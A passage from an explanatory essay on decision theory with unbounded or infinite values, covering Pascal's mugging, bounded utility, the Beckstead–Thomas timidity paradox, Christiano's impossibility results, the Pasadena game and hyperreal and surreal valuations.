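If you give the stranger's story a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>, his offer is worth at most 10<sup>−15</sup> × 10<sup>11</sup> lives, or a ten-thousandth of a life. If $5,000 would save a life elsewhere, five dollars would save a thousandth of a life, so you refuse him. Adding more arrows to his number doesn't raise this limit. If the sky opens and you raise the probability to 1 in 1,000, the offer is worth 100 million lives and you pay.

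A ceiling and a floor also make every expected value finite, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it. For example, the sum in which saving 3↑↑n lives had probability 2<sup>−n</sup> grew without limit when every life counted equally. With this ceiling, the sum is about 25 billion, and all the hypotheses after the twentieth together add less than 100,000.

But the ceiling has to be low to justify refusing the stranger's offer. At a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>, any ceiling above a trillion lives makes accepting the offer better than giving the five dollars elsewhere. Such a low ceiling also makes a future of 10<sup>80</sup> happy life-centuries worth less than a trillion lives today.

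### Savage's axioms

One argument for a ceiling comes from the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered a person who ranks every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to the ways the world might be. If the ranking satisfies his axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, and you can work out both the probabilities and the utilities from the ranking. It turns out that the utilities must also be bounded. Two consequences of the axioms are enough to show why:

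- If two acts differ only in some cases that have a chance of occurring, and the first has better outcomes in those cases, then the first act is better.
- If one act is at least as good as every outcome a second act could have, then it is at least as good as the second act.

If utility has no ceiling, there could be a St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, measured in utility. Cutting the lowest prize from 2 to 1 makes the game slightly worse, because nothing else changes. But the worse game still has infinite expected utility, so it is better than any single prize in the original. By the second principle, it is at least as good as the original, which is a contradiction.

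The argument requires you to rank games with infinitely many possible prizes. The better-known axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern can cover only mixtures of finitely many options, and they allow unbounded utility.

Yudkowsky rejected a similar argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, who held that an agent with unbounded utility could lose for certain over an infinite series of bets. "The utility function is not up for grabs," Yudkowsky wrote, adding that he loved life without limit. Christiano had this remark in mind when he wrote parts of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), which derives contradictions from weaker assumptions than Savage's. Yudkowsky's reply is fair up to a point, because a proof that your convictions conflict doesn't establish that you should give up the one about the value of life. Finding that you don't really hold that conviction would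 be a better reason to give it up.

### A certain 10<sup>100</sup> lives or a gamble on more

Mennen's 2017 post gives a reason of this kind, using a choice between two futures. In the first, humanity is certain to grow into a civilisation of 10<sup>100</sup> people with long and happy lives. In the second, there is a 10 per cent chance of 10<sup>102</sup> such people and a 90 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct now. If every life counts equally, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10<sup>102</sup> = 10<sup>101</sup> lives, ten times as much as the certain future. Mennen thinks almost everyone would choose the certain future and consider the gamble crazy.

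Most of the usual reasons for refusing the stranger don't apply here, because nobody is lying and the probabilities are ordinary. One reader suggested that people dislike extinction itself, apart from the lives it prevents. Mennen answered that large enough populations would make any fixed penalty for extinction negligible.

Another reader thought the example only showed that people can't picture such numbers and treat 10<sup>100</sup> and 10<sup>102</sup> like 100 and 102. This reader would tentatively take the gamble. Mennen knew about this bias but still couldn't accept a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything for a hundredfold increase "after already winning pretty decisively". The reader also argued that valuing people's experiences for their own sake seems to mean valuing each one equally, since a pig on a factory farm suffers no less when other pigs suffer in the same way. Mennen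 thought you could value experiences for their own sake and still give less weight to each new one that closely resembles the others.

The example is good evidence that most people don't value lives in strict proportion to their number, but it doesn't show that the value they place on lives has a ceiling. If value grew as the square root of the population, the two futures would be equally good. If it grew as the logarithm, the certain future would be almost ten times as good. Neither function has a ceiling, so the stranger can overcome both by naming a large enough number. Even taking the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3 removes only about one level from a tower of more than seven trillion. Value must have a ceiling to prevent him from succeeding by adding more arrows.

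### The devil's 50,000 trades

A person who accepts Mennen's gamble could face it again with larger numbers. Ten rounds would leave a one in ten billion chance of 10<sup>120</sup> lives. The first round is easy to refuse because it carries a 90 per cent chance of extinction. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of trades that are much harder to refuse.

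You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years at 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
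| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | just under 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 10<sup>−21</sup> |

An hour later you have made 50,000 trades, and you die that night. Each trade seemed clearly good, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Readers of Christiano's post pointed out that Yudkowsky had already published essentially the same argument as the "Lifespan Dilemma", crediting a comment by Dai.

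Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- It is timid, which means that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It is reckless, which means that for any certain payoff and any probability above zero, some finite payoff at that probability is better.
- It is non-transitive, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

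The proof follows the devil's method. If a ranking isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for each small decrease in probability. Finitely many small decreases take you from certainty to any probability above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

For an agent who maximises expected value, being timid is the same as having a ceiling on value. Suppose the formula with a ceiling of 100 billion applies to your happy years. You would accept the first 14 trades, for a 98.6 per cent chance of 100 trillion years. You would refuse the fifteenth, even if the devil offered 3↑↑↑3 years, because your ticket is already worth more than 99.9 per cent of the ceiling if it pays out. That seems a sensible place to stop, although it means refusing any number of extra years to avoid an extra risk of about one in a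 thousand.

### What a timid agent has to accept

Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that this is no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas change the prize in small steps. First, winning usually saves 10,000 people, but in one win out of 100 it saves 999. Next, it usually saves 100,000, but in that one win out of 100 it saves 998. Each step multiplies the number saved in the likely case by ten and lowers the number saved in the unlikely case by one, and the likely case is 99 times as likely. After 1,000 steps, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people and otherwise save nobody. If every step is an improvement, the timid theory is wrong. Its defender has to say that at some step, one life in the unlikely case matters at least as much as the tenfold increase in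 the likely one.

A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes your choices depend on people you can't affect. Suppose you apply the same formula to every happy life in the universe, and distant galaxies contain 10<sup>20</sup> of them. The world is then so close to its ceiling that one more life adds almost nothing. Closing the remaining gap, as the stranger's 3↑↑↑3 lives would, is worth 10<sup>20</sup> times as much as adding one life. At a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>, his offer is worth 100,000 such lives, so you should pay him. If the galaxies are empty and few people have ever lived, you should refuse.

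A different curve would avoid this result. If every 100 billion lives halved the remaining gap to the cap, distant lives would reduce the value of one life and of the stranger's offer in the same proportion. But Beckstead and Thomas have a version that affects every timid theory, using a case with probability p and a separate case with a tiny probability q.

| | Case with probability p | Case with probability q | Otherwise |
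|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | n lives | 0 | 0 |
| First option | n lives | n lives | 0 |
| Second option | n + N lives | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, n people live in another galaxy whatever you do. The first option creates n lives with probability q, and the second creates N lives with probability p. Even if N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q, a timid theory sometimes implies that the second option is not better. Under such a theory, the people in the other galaxy are part of the payoff, so the first option makes a good outcome slightly more likely, while the second only improves an outcome that is already good.

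Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes a similar objection about the past. If value has a ceiling, which of two options is better today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, so you might have to study Egyptology before deciding. You could avoid this dependence on distant people by applying the ceiling only to the difference you make, as in the first calculation with the stranger. But you would then value saving a person less because you had already saved many others.

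Wilkinson also objects that a ceiling makes choices depend on scale. Under the formula, a 90 per cent chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain, but if you multiply both numbers by a trillion, the certain option becomes better. Wilkinson thinks this reversal is a mistake for anyone who gives every life the same value. Mennen's example suggests that most people want their choices to depend on scale. You would probably take a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 strangers over saving one for certain, but you probably wouldn't gamble a civilisation of 10<sup>100</sup> people on the same odds.

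A ceiling on value can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good records of a happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of misery. One policy modestly helps everyone alive if the records are true, and another helps a few people if they are false. With a ceiling, the second policy may be better, because if the past was good, the world's total value is already close to the ceiling and helping everyone adds very little.

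A floor seems even harder to accept. Near the floor, you would accept vastly more years of torture to make the torture very slightly less likely, even though later years of suffering don't seem less bad than earlier ones. But without a floor, the stranger can go back to his original threat to kill people, and the expected values can diverge downwards.

### What a reckless agent has to accept

A reckless agent prefers the devil's last ticket to the first. Wilkinson defends a closely related view, which he calls fanaticism, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, but 1 in 100 is a far larger probability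 than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, and refusing the last ticket doesn't seem to be the same kind of mistake.

Recklessness also brings back the St Petersburg game, even for someone who doesn't use expected values. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff and choose a second one large enough that a one-in-two chance of it is better than the first for certain. They choose a third so that a one-in-four chance of it is better than the second, and so on. A game that offers all of these chances is better than every prize it could pay. So if you have two separate games of this kind and play the first, you will want to trade whatever you win for the unplayed second, even though the two games were equally good beforehand.

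A reckless agent will also give up any finite payoff for a tiny chance of an infinite one. If a tiny chance of some finite number of years is better than a certain good life, then the same chance of infinitely many years must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build an extremely good utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and continue until they are certain it can't succeed.

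Believing that value has a ceiling may not be enough to avoid recklessness. Suppose you are unsure which theory of value is right, and you treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Suppose you also prefer one option to another whenever every theory you take seriously ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of these functions is unbounded, the sum is too, however small that function's weight. The stranger can exploit this just as they can exploit a small doubt about the leverage penalty. Beckstead and Thomas note that you could avoid the problem by following only the theory you find most likely.

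The remaining choice is to give up transitivity. You could then accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could charge you a fee to get your first ticket back, then offer you the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, although they think their results could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

### A lottery that is better than itself

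Beckstead and Thomas rely on transitivity, but Christiano gets a contradiction without it. His first result uses three assumptions about preferences between lotteries:

- **Antisymmetry:** if A is better than B, then B isn't better than A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
- **Dominance:** if you replace every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery becomes better.

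For example, suppose the outcomes are saving nobody, one life, three lives, nine lives and so on. Consider a lottery with the chances in the second column, and replace each prize with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up.

| Prize | Chance | Replacement: a coin flip between | Chance of the original prize afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | nothing and 1 life | 1/2 |
| 1 life | 1/4 | nothing and 3 lives | 1/4 |
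| 3 lives | 1/8 | nothing and 9 lives | 1/8 |
| 9 lives | 1/16 | nothing and 27 lives | 1/16 |

Every replacement is an improvement, because a 50% chance of saving three lives is better than saving one for certain, and so on. But the coin flips leave the overall chances unchanged. For example, the chance of saving one life is still one in four, because half of the cases in which you used to save nobody now save one life. Dominance therefore implies that the lottery is better than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

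The second result allows outcomes that are arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It relies only on a weaker principle, that if every lottery in a mixture is better than a given outcome, the mixture is better than that outcome too, and likewise for worse. Suppose you have a one-in-two chance of saving one life, a one-in-four chance of killing three people, a one-in-eight chance of saving nine, and so on. If you pair the first chance with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is bad on balance. If you leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group is good. By the principle, the lottery is then both worse and better than doing nothing.

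Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to reject unbounded utilities, although he admits that you can't necessarily choose what you care about. For someone determined to keep them, he suggests no longer basing decisions on probabilities. He has since become more sympathetic to giving up dominance, but he proves a further contradiction from a principle he finds even harder to deny: if you are indifferent between an outcome and each of several lotteries, you should be indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of the lotteries.

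Readers objected that all these lotteries have infinitely many outcomes. One argued that unbounded utilities are fine if extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough, which is what a leverage penalty is meant to ensure. Christiano answered that you would still have preferences about the lotteries in a thought experiment, even if you were sure you would never face one. He also thought it was hard to combine unbounded utility with a restriction to finite lotteries, because if you might face any of infinitely many decisions during your life, your parents already faced an infinite mixture of outcomes when they decided how to raise you.

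### Trouble for utilitarians

Standard utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare without a ceiling, so these results apply to it directly. The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argue that unbounded utility is irrational. In one version of their argument, you are about to play a St Petersburg game, and a genie offers to tell you the result in advance. Any result will be finite, so after hearing it you would pay $100 to exchange it for a new game with the same odds. But before you hear the result, your own game is as good as the new one and therefore better than the new one minus $100. Since you can predict this exchange, you would pay the genie $50 not to tell you. You either pay to avoid harmless information or end up with something you knew from the start was worse.

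Two further proofs concern principles that philosophers use to argue for utilitarianism. Both proofs assume that an option is at least as good as another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. They also assume impartiality, which means that it doesn't matter who has a given level of welfare. Zachary Goodsell shows that, with a weak further assumption, these assumptions conflict with the principle that options are equally good if they give each person the same prospects. Russell shows that they conflict with the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect. Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism relies on a principle closely related to the first of these principles, and the Egyptology objection relies on the second.

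Some critics conclude that utilitarianism is either irrational or undermined by the arguments for it. The second charge is stronger, because few people will ever meet Russell and Isaacs's genie. But that charge doesn't make a ceiling on value more attractive, even though it weakens the case for utilitarianism, because timid theories also let unaffected people influence a choice, as the example of the distant galaxies showed. They do so even with finitely many outcomes.

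### Ignoring small probabilities

Instead of capping value, you could ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended the idea. With a threshold of one in a billion, you would ignore the stranger in the alley but take him seriously once the sky opened.

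Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy only if you face enough gambles for the results to average out, and you live only once. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on the choices of many agents, so even long shots will pay off if enough people take them. But at odds of 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, ten billion people would each have to make 100 billion such choices to produce one success on average.

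A more serious problem is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely you describe it. Suppose the devil offers a one-in-two chance of ten happy years, and you ignore probabilities below 1 in 1,000. If you count 1,000 equally likely ways those years could go as separate outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 2,000, so you would ignore them all and conclude that the offer was worthless. If a number is chosen at random between 0 and 1, every exact result has a probability of zero, so you would ignore every possible result.

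Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extremes of a prospect instead of individual improbable outcomes. You rank the outcomes from worst to best, then ignore the worst and the best, up to some small total probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting the ten happy years into 1,000 versions then makes no difference, because the versions together still have a probability of one half.

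However, any threshold makes tiny differences in probability enormously important. Under the repaired rule, if a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life. The rule also still allows long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, you would give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough, which hardly seems more sensible than doing so for a 0.00001 chance.

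A threshold can also reverse your choice when you combine lotteries, as Christiano points out. Suppose the threshold is again 1 in 1,000, and you prefer a 1 in 600 chance of saving 10,000 people to saving one person for certain. Now suppose your choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and you have to decide before the toss. The chance of saving 10,000 people is now 1 in 1,200, so you ignore it and choose the 1 in 2 chance of saving one person. If the coin lands heads, you will wish you had chosen differently.

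### Being dogmatic about large stakes

Instead of capping value or using a probability threshold, you can give a hypothesis a lower prior the more it says you could affect, and give infinite stakes a probability of zero. People often call this view dogmatic. It resembles the leverage penalty but lacks the argument from counting nodes, so an obvious objection is that you are choosing your beliefs to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

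Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to base such a prior on experience. He suggested that your past experience might lead you to expect the value of your actions to follow a bell curve centred on zero, which makes enormous effects extremely unlikely. But ordinary experience seems a poor guide to whether a stranger comes from outside the universe.

One defender of the dogmatic view instead compares it to Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you started by treating all possible sequences of 100 flips as equally likely, the next flip still has a one-in-two chance of landing heads, so you have learned nothing from the first 99. You can't learn from experience without assuming beforehand that simple patterns are more likely. That is the reason to assume it, since using experience to justify it would be circular. The defender argues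 that we should likewise assume our actions don't have infinite expected value, because otherwise we couldn't make decisions, and that if this assumption is wrong, we would have failed without it too.

The view allows some long shots. If you have a one in N chance of deciding an election that affects N people, voting can be worthwhile, because there are good reasons for that estimate. The view only excludes enormous stakes when the sole reason for giving them weight is that you can't rule them out.

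The comparison with Occam's razor is only partly convincing, because other approaches, such as a ceiling on value, can also make decisions possible. The prior of zero for infinite stakes is hard to defend too. One critic imagined waking up in what appears to be the heaven of the Bible and living there for thousands of years. With a zero prior, you would still have to be certain that it would end. The prior's defender replied that a probability of zero needn't express certainty. In Savage's theory, probabilities describe how you choose between bets, so a zero may only mean that you won't base decisions on an infinite payoff.

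But Savage's theory conflicts with the rest of the dogmatic view, which keeps utility unbounded. His axioms cover every possible act, including St Petersburg games you are sure nobody will offer you, and they require utility to be bounded whatever your prior. If you accept all of his axioms, you don't need a steep prior to keep expected values finite.

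## Comparing options whose values are infinite or undefined

If you reject both a ceiling on value and a cut-off for small probabilities, you can still change how you compare options. Some decision theorists compare options in pairs, because the expected difference between two options' payoffs can be a definite number even when each option's expected value is infinite or undefined. Others replace ∞ with a number system in which one infinite value can be half of another.

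### A sum that depends on its order

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. You flip a coin until it lands heads, as in the St Petersburg game. If the first head comes on flip n, you win 2<sup>n</sup>/n dollars if n is odd and lose that amount if n is even. The Altadena game is the same except that you get one dollar more whatever happens.

| First head on flip | Chance | Pasadena payoff | Adds to expected value | Altadena payoff |
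|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 11/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |

In this order, the Pasadena terms 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … add up to about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If you take two losses after each gain, the sum becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is about 0.35. *Great Expectations* (Chen and Rubio, 2015) gives an order in which the total grows without limit, and a theorem by Bernhard Riemann implies that you can get any total by choosing the right order. Even the order of the flips isn't clearly the right one, because you could run the same game with one spin of a wheel that has a sector for every prize, and then no order would be more natural than another.

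The Altadena game is obviously better than the Pasadena game, yet its expected value is undefined too. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory solves this by subtracting before adding. For each way the coin could fall, you take the difference between the two payoffs and multiply it by the chance. As Meacham explains in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, the result is

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 1) + … = 1

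These terms have the same total in any order, so the Altadena game is better by exactly one dollar. Subtraction would also help with Kokotajlo's funnel if giving to the net charity saved one child and left every remote possibility unchanged.

The method fails if each game has its own coin. A huge gain in one game can then coincide with a huge loss in the other, and the differences have no definite total. The method also can't compare the Pasadena game with not playing, because the difference is then the Pasadena game itself. It doesn't apply when your choice changes how likely the states are.

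Meacham's remedy is to match the two options' payoffs by rank, from worst to best. Suppose a small bet wins or loses you $1 on a fair coin. A big bet wins or loses you $2, but a friend who hears about it will switch to a coin that favours you two to one. In the lowest third of cases, the big bet is $1 worse (−2 against −1). In the next sixth it is $3 better (2 against −1), and in the top half it is $1 better (2 against 1). Weighting each difference by its probability gives −1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2, so the big bet is better by about 67 cents. Matching by rank also makes the Altadena game one dollar better than the Pasadena game when the two are played with different coins.

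To compare the Pasadena game with not playing, Meacham draws on Kenny Easwaran's rule of counting only payoffs up to a certain size and then steadily raising that limit. Since the Pasadena payoffs grow in size with each flip after the second, the rule adds the terms in the order of the flips, which makes the game worth about 69 cents.

### Averages over many plays

In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), Easwaran had earlier proposed valuing a game by your average winnings per play as you keep playing it. With an ordinary bet, this average settles to the expected value. In the Pasadena game it never settles for good, because every so often an enormous gain or loss shifts it again.

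But these upsets become less important. The chance of a gain or loss of at least 2<sup>n</sup>/n is about 2/2<sup>n</sup>, and the size times the chance is 2/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A standard theorem then implies that if you choose a large enough number of plays in advance, your average will very probably be close to 69 cents. Easwaran calls this 69-cent value the game's weak expectation. Valued this way, the game would be worth playing for 50 cents but not for a dollar.

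It isn't clear why someone who will play a game only once should care about its weak expectation. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, also doubt that the weak expectation is a rational price for a game, and prefer to bound utility.

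Bartha (2016) proved in *Making Do Without Expectations* that some games have no weak expectation. In the Agnesi game, for instance, gains and losses of the same size are equally likely, but very large ones are so common that the average of a million plays is as unpredictable as a single play.

### Why the future may have no expected value

You could ignore all this if nobody ever faced such a game. Wilkinson considers two reasons to think we do. One is that somebody might offer a Pasadena game some day, and even a tiny chance of this would make the expected value of the whole future undefined. He doesn't find this very convincing, because you might reasonably claim to know it will never happen.

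His better argument uses a model of the distant future in which civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe stops them from affecting each other. A disaster in one cluster then can't harm the rest. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out.

Suppose we start with one cluster, and on average a cluster lasts a million years and founds one other. After 999 million years, the chance that any clusters remain is one in 1,000, but if any do, there are 1,000 of them on average. The expected number is therefore still one, as it is at every other time. Adding up the expected number for each million years gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, even though the clusters are certain to die out eventually and the actual total is always finite.

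If life in the clusters might be good or bad on average, the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, and their sum is undefined. Wilkinson calls a simplified version of this prospect the Aquila game. Even a small probability that the model is right makes the expected value of every option undefined.

Wilkinson considers several objections. One is that a catastrophe could strike all the clusters at once, but the argument requires only some chance that no such catastrophe is physically possible. Another is that future lives may be more likely to be good than bad, but a smaller chance of an infinite expected loss is still enough. The most serious objection is that growth may have a limit. If our descendants can reach only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, as Yudkowsky estimated, the total value has a ceiling and the expected value is finite. The argument therefore requires some chance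 that growth has no such limit, for example because future people learn to create new universes. He thinks we can't rule this out.

He tests rules for comparing options on five simplified choices. The table shows which of them each rule can rank.

| Choice | Matching by rank | Weak expectation | Wilkinson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cereal to eat, with no known effect on the future | Yes | No | Yes |
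| Whether to save a child today | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether to make life better if civilisation survives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether to make survival more likely | No | No | Yes |
| A choice with several of these effects | No | No | Yes |

Weak expectations always fail for the Aquila game because an average over many plays is at least as unpredictable as one play. Matching by rank works only if the options give the same chance of playing the game. Otherwise, the differences include both positive and negative infinite amounts.

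### Trimming both ends equally

To apply Wilkinson's rule, which he calls Invariant Value Theory, you rank an option's outcomes from worst to best and leave out the same small share at each end. You then calculate the expected value of the rest and see what number it approaches as that share shrinks towards zero. The repaired threshold rule that Beckstead and Thomas discuss also ignores both ends, but the share it ignores stays fixed.

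If the Aquila game is equally likely to turn out well or badly, the gains and losses cancel no matter how little you trim, so the game is worth zero. If you also save one life today, the total is one.

A lopsided game is harder to evaluate. Suppose the future is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. Either way, at least a million lives are at stake, and the chance that more than x million are at stake is 1/√x.

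| Share trimmed from each end | Good outcomes add (millions) | Bad outcomes subtract (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35.4 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 359.4 | 159.6 | 199.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,599.4 | 1,599.6 | 1,999.8 |

The total grows without limit, so Wilkinson trims two options in the same way and tracks the difference between them as the trimmed share shrinks. Suppose you could raise the chance that civilisation survives to play this game from 50 to 51 per cent. If you trim one part in 10,000 from each end, the improvement is worth about 20 million lives. If you trim one part in a million, it is worth about two billion. Because this figure eventually exceeds any finite number as you trim less, the rule ranks the improvement above saving any finite number of people today. It would do so even if the increase were a billionth of a per cent.

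Wilkinson calls this implication surprising, but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has it. It also makes the ranking depend heavily on whether the future is more likely to be good than bad. If the probability of a good future were 0.4 and of a bad one 0.6, a slightly higher chance of extinction would rank above any finite good, and at even odds survival would be worth nothing.

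The rule also breaks the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses their order. A guaranteed gain of a million lives beats the even Aquila game, which is worth zero. If a coin flip decides whether you get the option you chose or the lopsided game from the table, choosing the guaranteed gain gives you a 0.3 chance of a good future of the Aquila kind and a 0.2 chance of a bad one. Choosing the even game makes those chances 0.55 and 0.45.

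After trimming, the total is roughly the difference between two squares, that of the good chance minus that of the bad one, divided by the share trimmed. The difference is 0.05 for the certain gain and 0.10 for the even game, so the even game is now ahead, by an amount that grows without limit as the share trimmed shrinks. Wilkinson replies that any rule that keeps independence has to give up some other very plausible condition.

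Another objection is that trimming both ends equally is arbitrary, since you could trim twice as much from one end as from the other and get a different answer. Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming always values a symmetrical prospect at its midpoint. This is a good reason to trim equally if you are neutral about risk, as he assumes.

### How a sum can equal ω or half of ω

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) gives infinite totals exact values. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. They grow past every finite number, so the usual answer is ∞, as it is for 2 + 2 + 2 + …. Ord instead treats the whole sequence of running totals as a number.

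| Sum | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0 + 1 + 1 + … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + … | 1/2, 1, 3/2, 2, … | ω/2 |

Numbers of this kind are called hyperreals. You add and multiply them one place at a time. The ordinary number 7 is the sequence 7, 7, 7, …, and ω is greater because its entries are larger from the eighth place onwards. It is also greater than 3↑↑↑3, because finitely many early exceptions don't matter.

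Suppose an endless future contains one century of happy life after another, and its value is ω. A one-in-two chance of that future has half the expected value in every century, so it is worth ω/2. This removes the tie in Pascal's Wager between wagering outright and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager. Small changes also count, because removing one happy century reduces the value to ω − 1.

The St Petersburg game gets a much smaller infinite value. Ord adds up its expected value by prize size rather than by number of flips. Prizes of up to n dollars contribute the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, so prizes of up to a million dollars contribute $19. The whole game is therefore worth the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down, which is infinite but less than a trillionth of ω.

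This breaks the continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between ω and nothing to be exactly as good as the St Petersburg game. Any positive ordinary probability of ω, however small, makes the gamble infinitely better than the game, and a probability of zero makes it worse. The two could be equally good only if the probability were infinitesimal (above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number). Ord thinks it is reasonable either to drop the axiom or to allow such probabilities.

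Another drawback is that the St Petersburg game is still worth more than any prize it can give. If you traded a guaranteed outcome of the same infinite value for a ticket, you would regret it whatever prize you won. Ord's best guess is that we have to accept this when infinite values are involved.

Doubling every prize should double the game's value, but adding by the size of the prizes gives a result two units short of double. Ord suggests adding outcomes from worst to best instead, the order Wilkinson's rule also uses.

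### Sums that need an ultrafilter

Running totals don't always show which of two values is greater. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, which alternate between positive and negative. To compare this sum with zero, you have to decide which of these totals to use.

A free ultrafilter settles all choices of this kind at once. For any set of places, either that set or its complement counts as large, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set. Any set that omits only finitely many places is large, and so is the intersection of any two large sets. The sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the set of odd places is large and −ω/2 if the set of even places is large. Nothing about the sum favours either answer. Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter in full, because constructing one requires the axiom of choice.

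Ord accepts a claim only if it holds for every ultrafilter. This lets him say that the sum isn't finite and that adding 7 to one of its terms makes it exactly 7 larger, but not whether it is positive. That is a serious gap for decisions, because often the sign is all you need to know. Mennen's ever-larger worlds, which alternately favour paying the stranger and refusing him, lead to the same difficulty.

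Choosing another number system wouldn't provide an explicit way to compare every pair of infinite worlds. Tarsney and Wilkinson report a proof that no explicitly describable ranking can do this while meeting two conditions: an improvement for everyone always makes a world better, and swapping finitely many people's positions makes no difference.

The order of the terms in an infinite sum matters too. Adding an empty period before the stream 1 + 2 + 3 + … gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + …, which is worth ω less although nobody's life has changed. Ord replies that making every period one unit worse would give the same stream, and that is surely a loss. The choice of a starting point is more troubling in space, which has no natural centre from which to count.

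If you only want to rank streams, you may not need hyperreals. Under the overtaking criterion, which economists already use, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This gives exactly the rankings that hold for every ultrafilter. Ord compares hyperreals with π. You could describe a circle's area using only polygons with more and more sides, but calculating with π is much easier. Hyperreals also give each option a number that you can multiply by a probability.

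### Surreal values for heaven

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) uses the surreal numbers, which John Conway built from sets alone. Each surreal number is greater than everything in its left-hand set and less than everything in its right-hand set. With both sets empty, you get 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, you get 1. With all the whole numbers on the left and nothing on the right, you get the infinite number ω, and putting ω on the right as well gives ω − 1. The system contains every real number, and the familiar rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing also apply to its infinite numbers.

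Three coin flips each give you an infinite good, worth ω, on heads. On tails, the first gives you nothing, the second gives you 10,000 units, and the third loses you 10,000. The standard calculation values all three at ∞. With surreal numbers, they are worth ω/2, ω/2 + 5,000 and ω/2 − 5,000, so you can rank them correctly.

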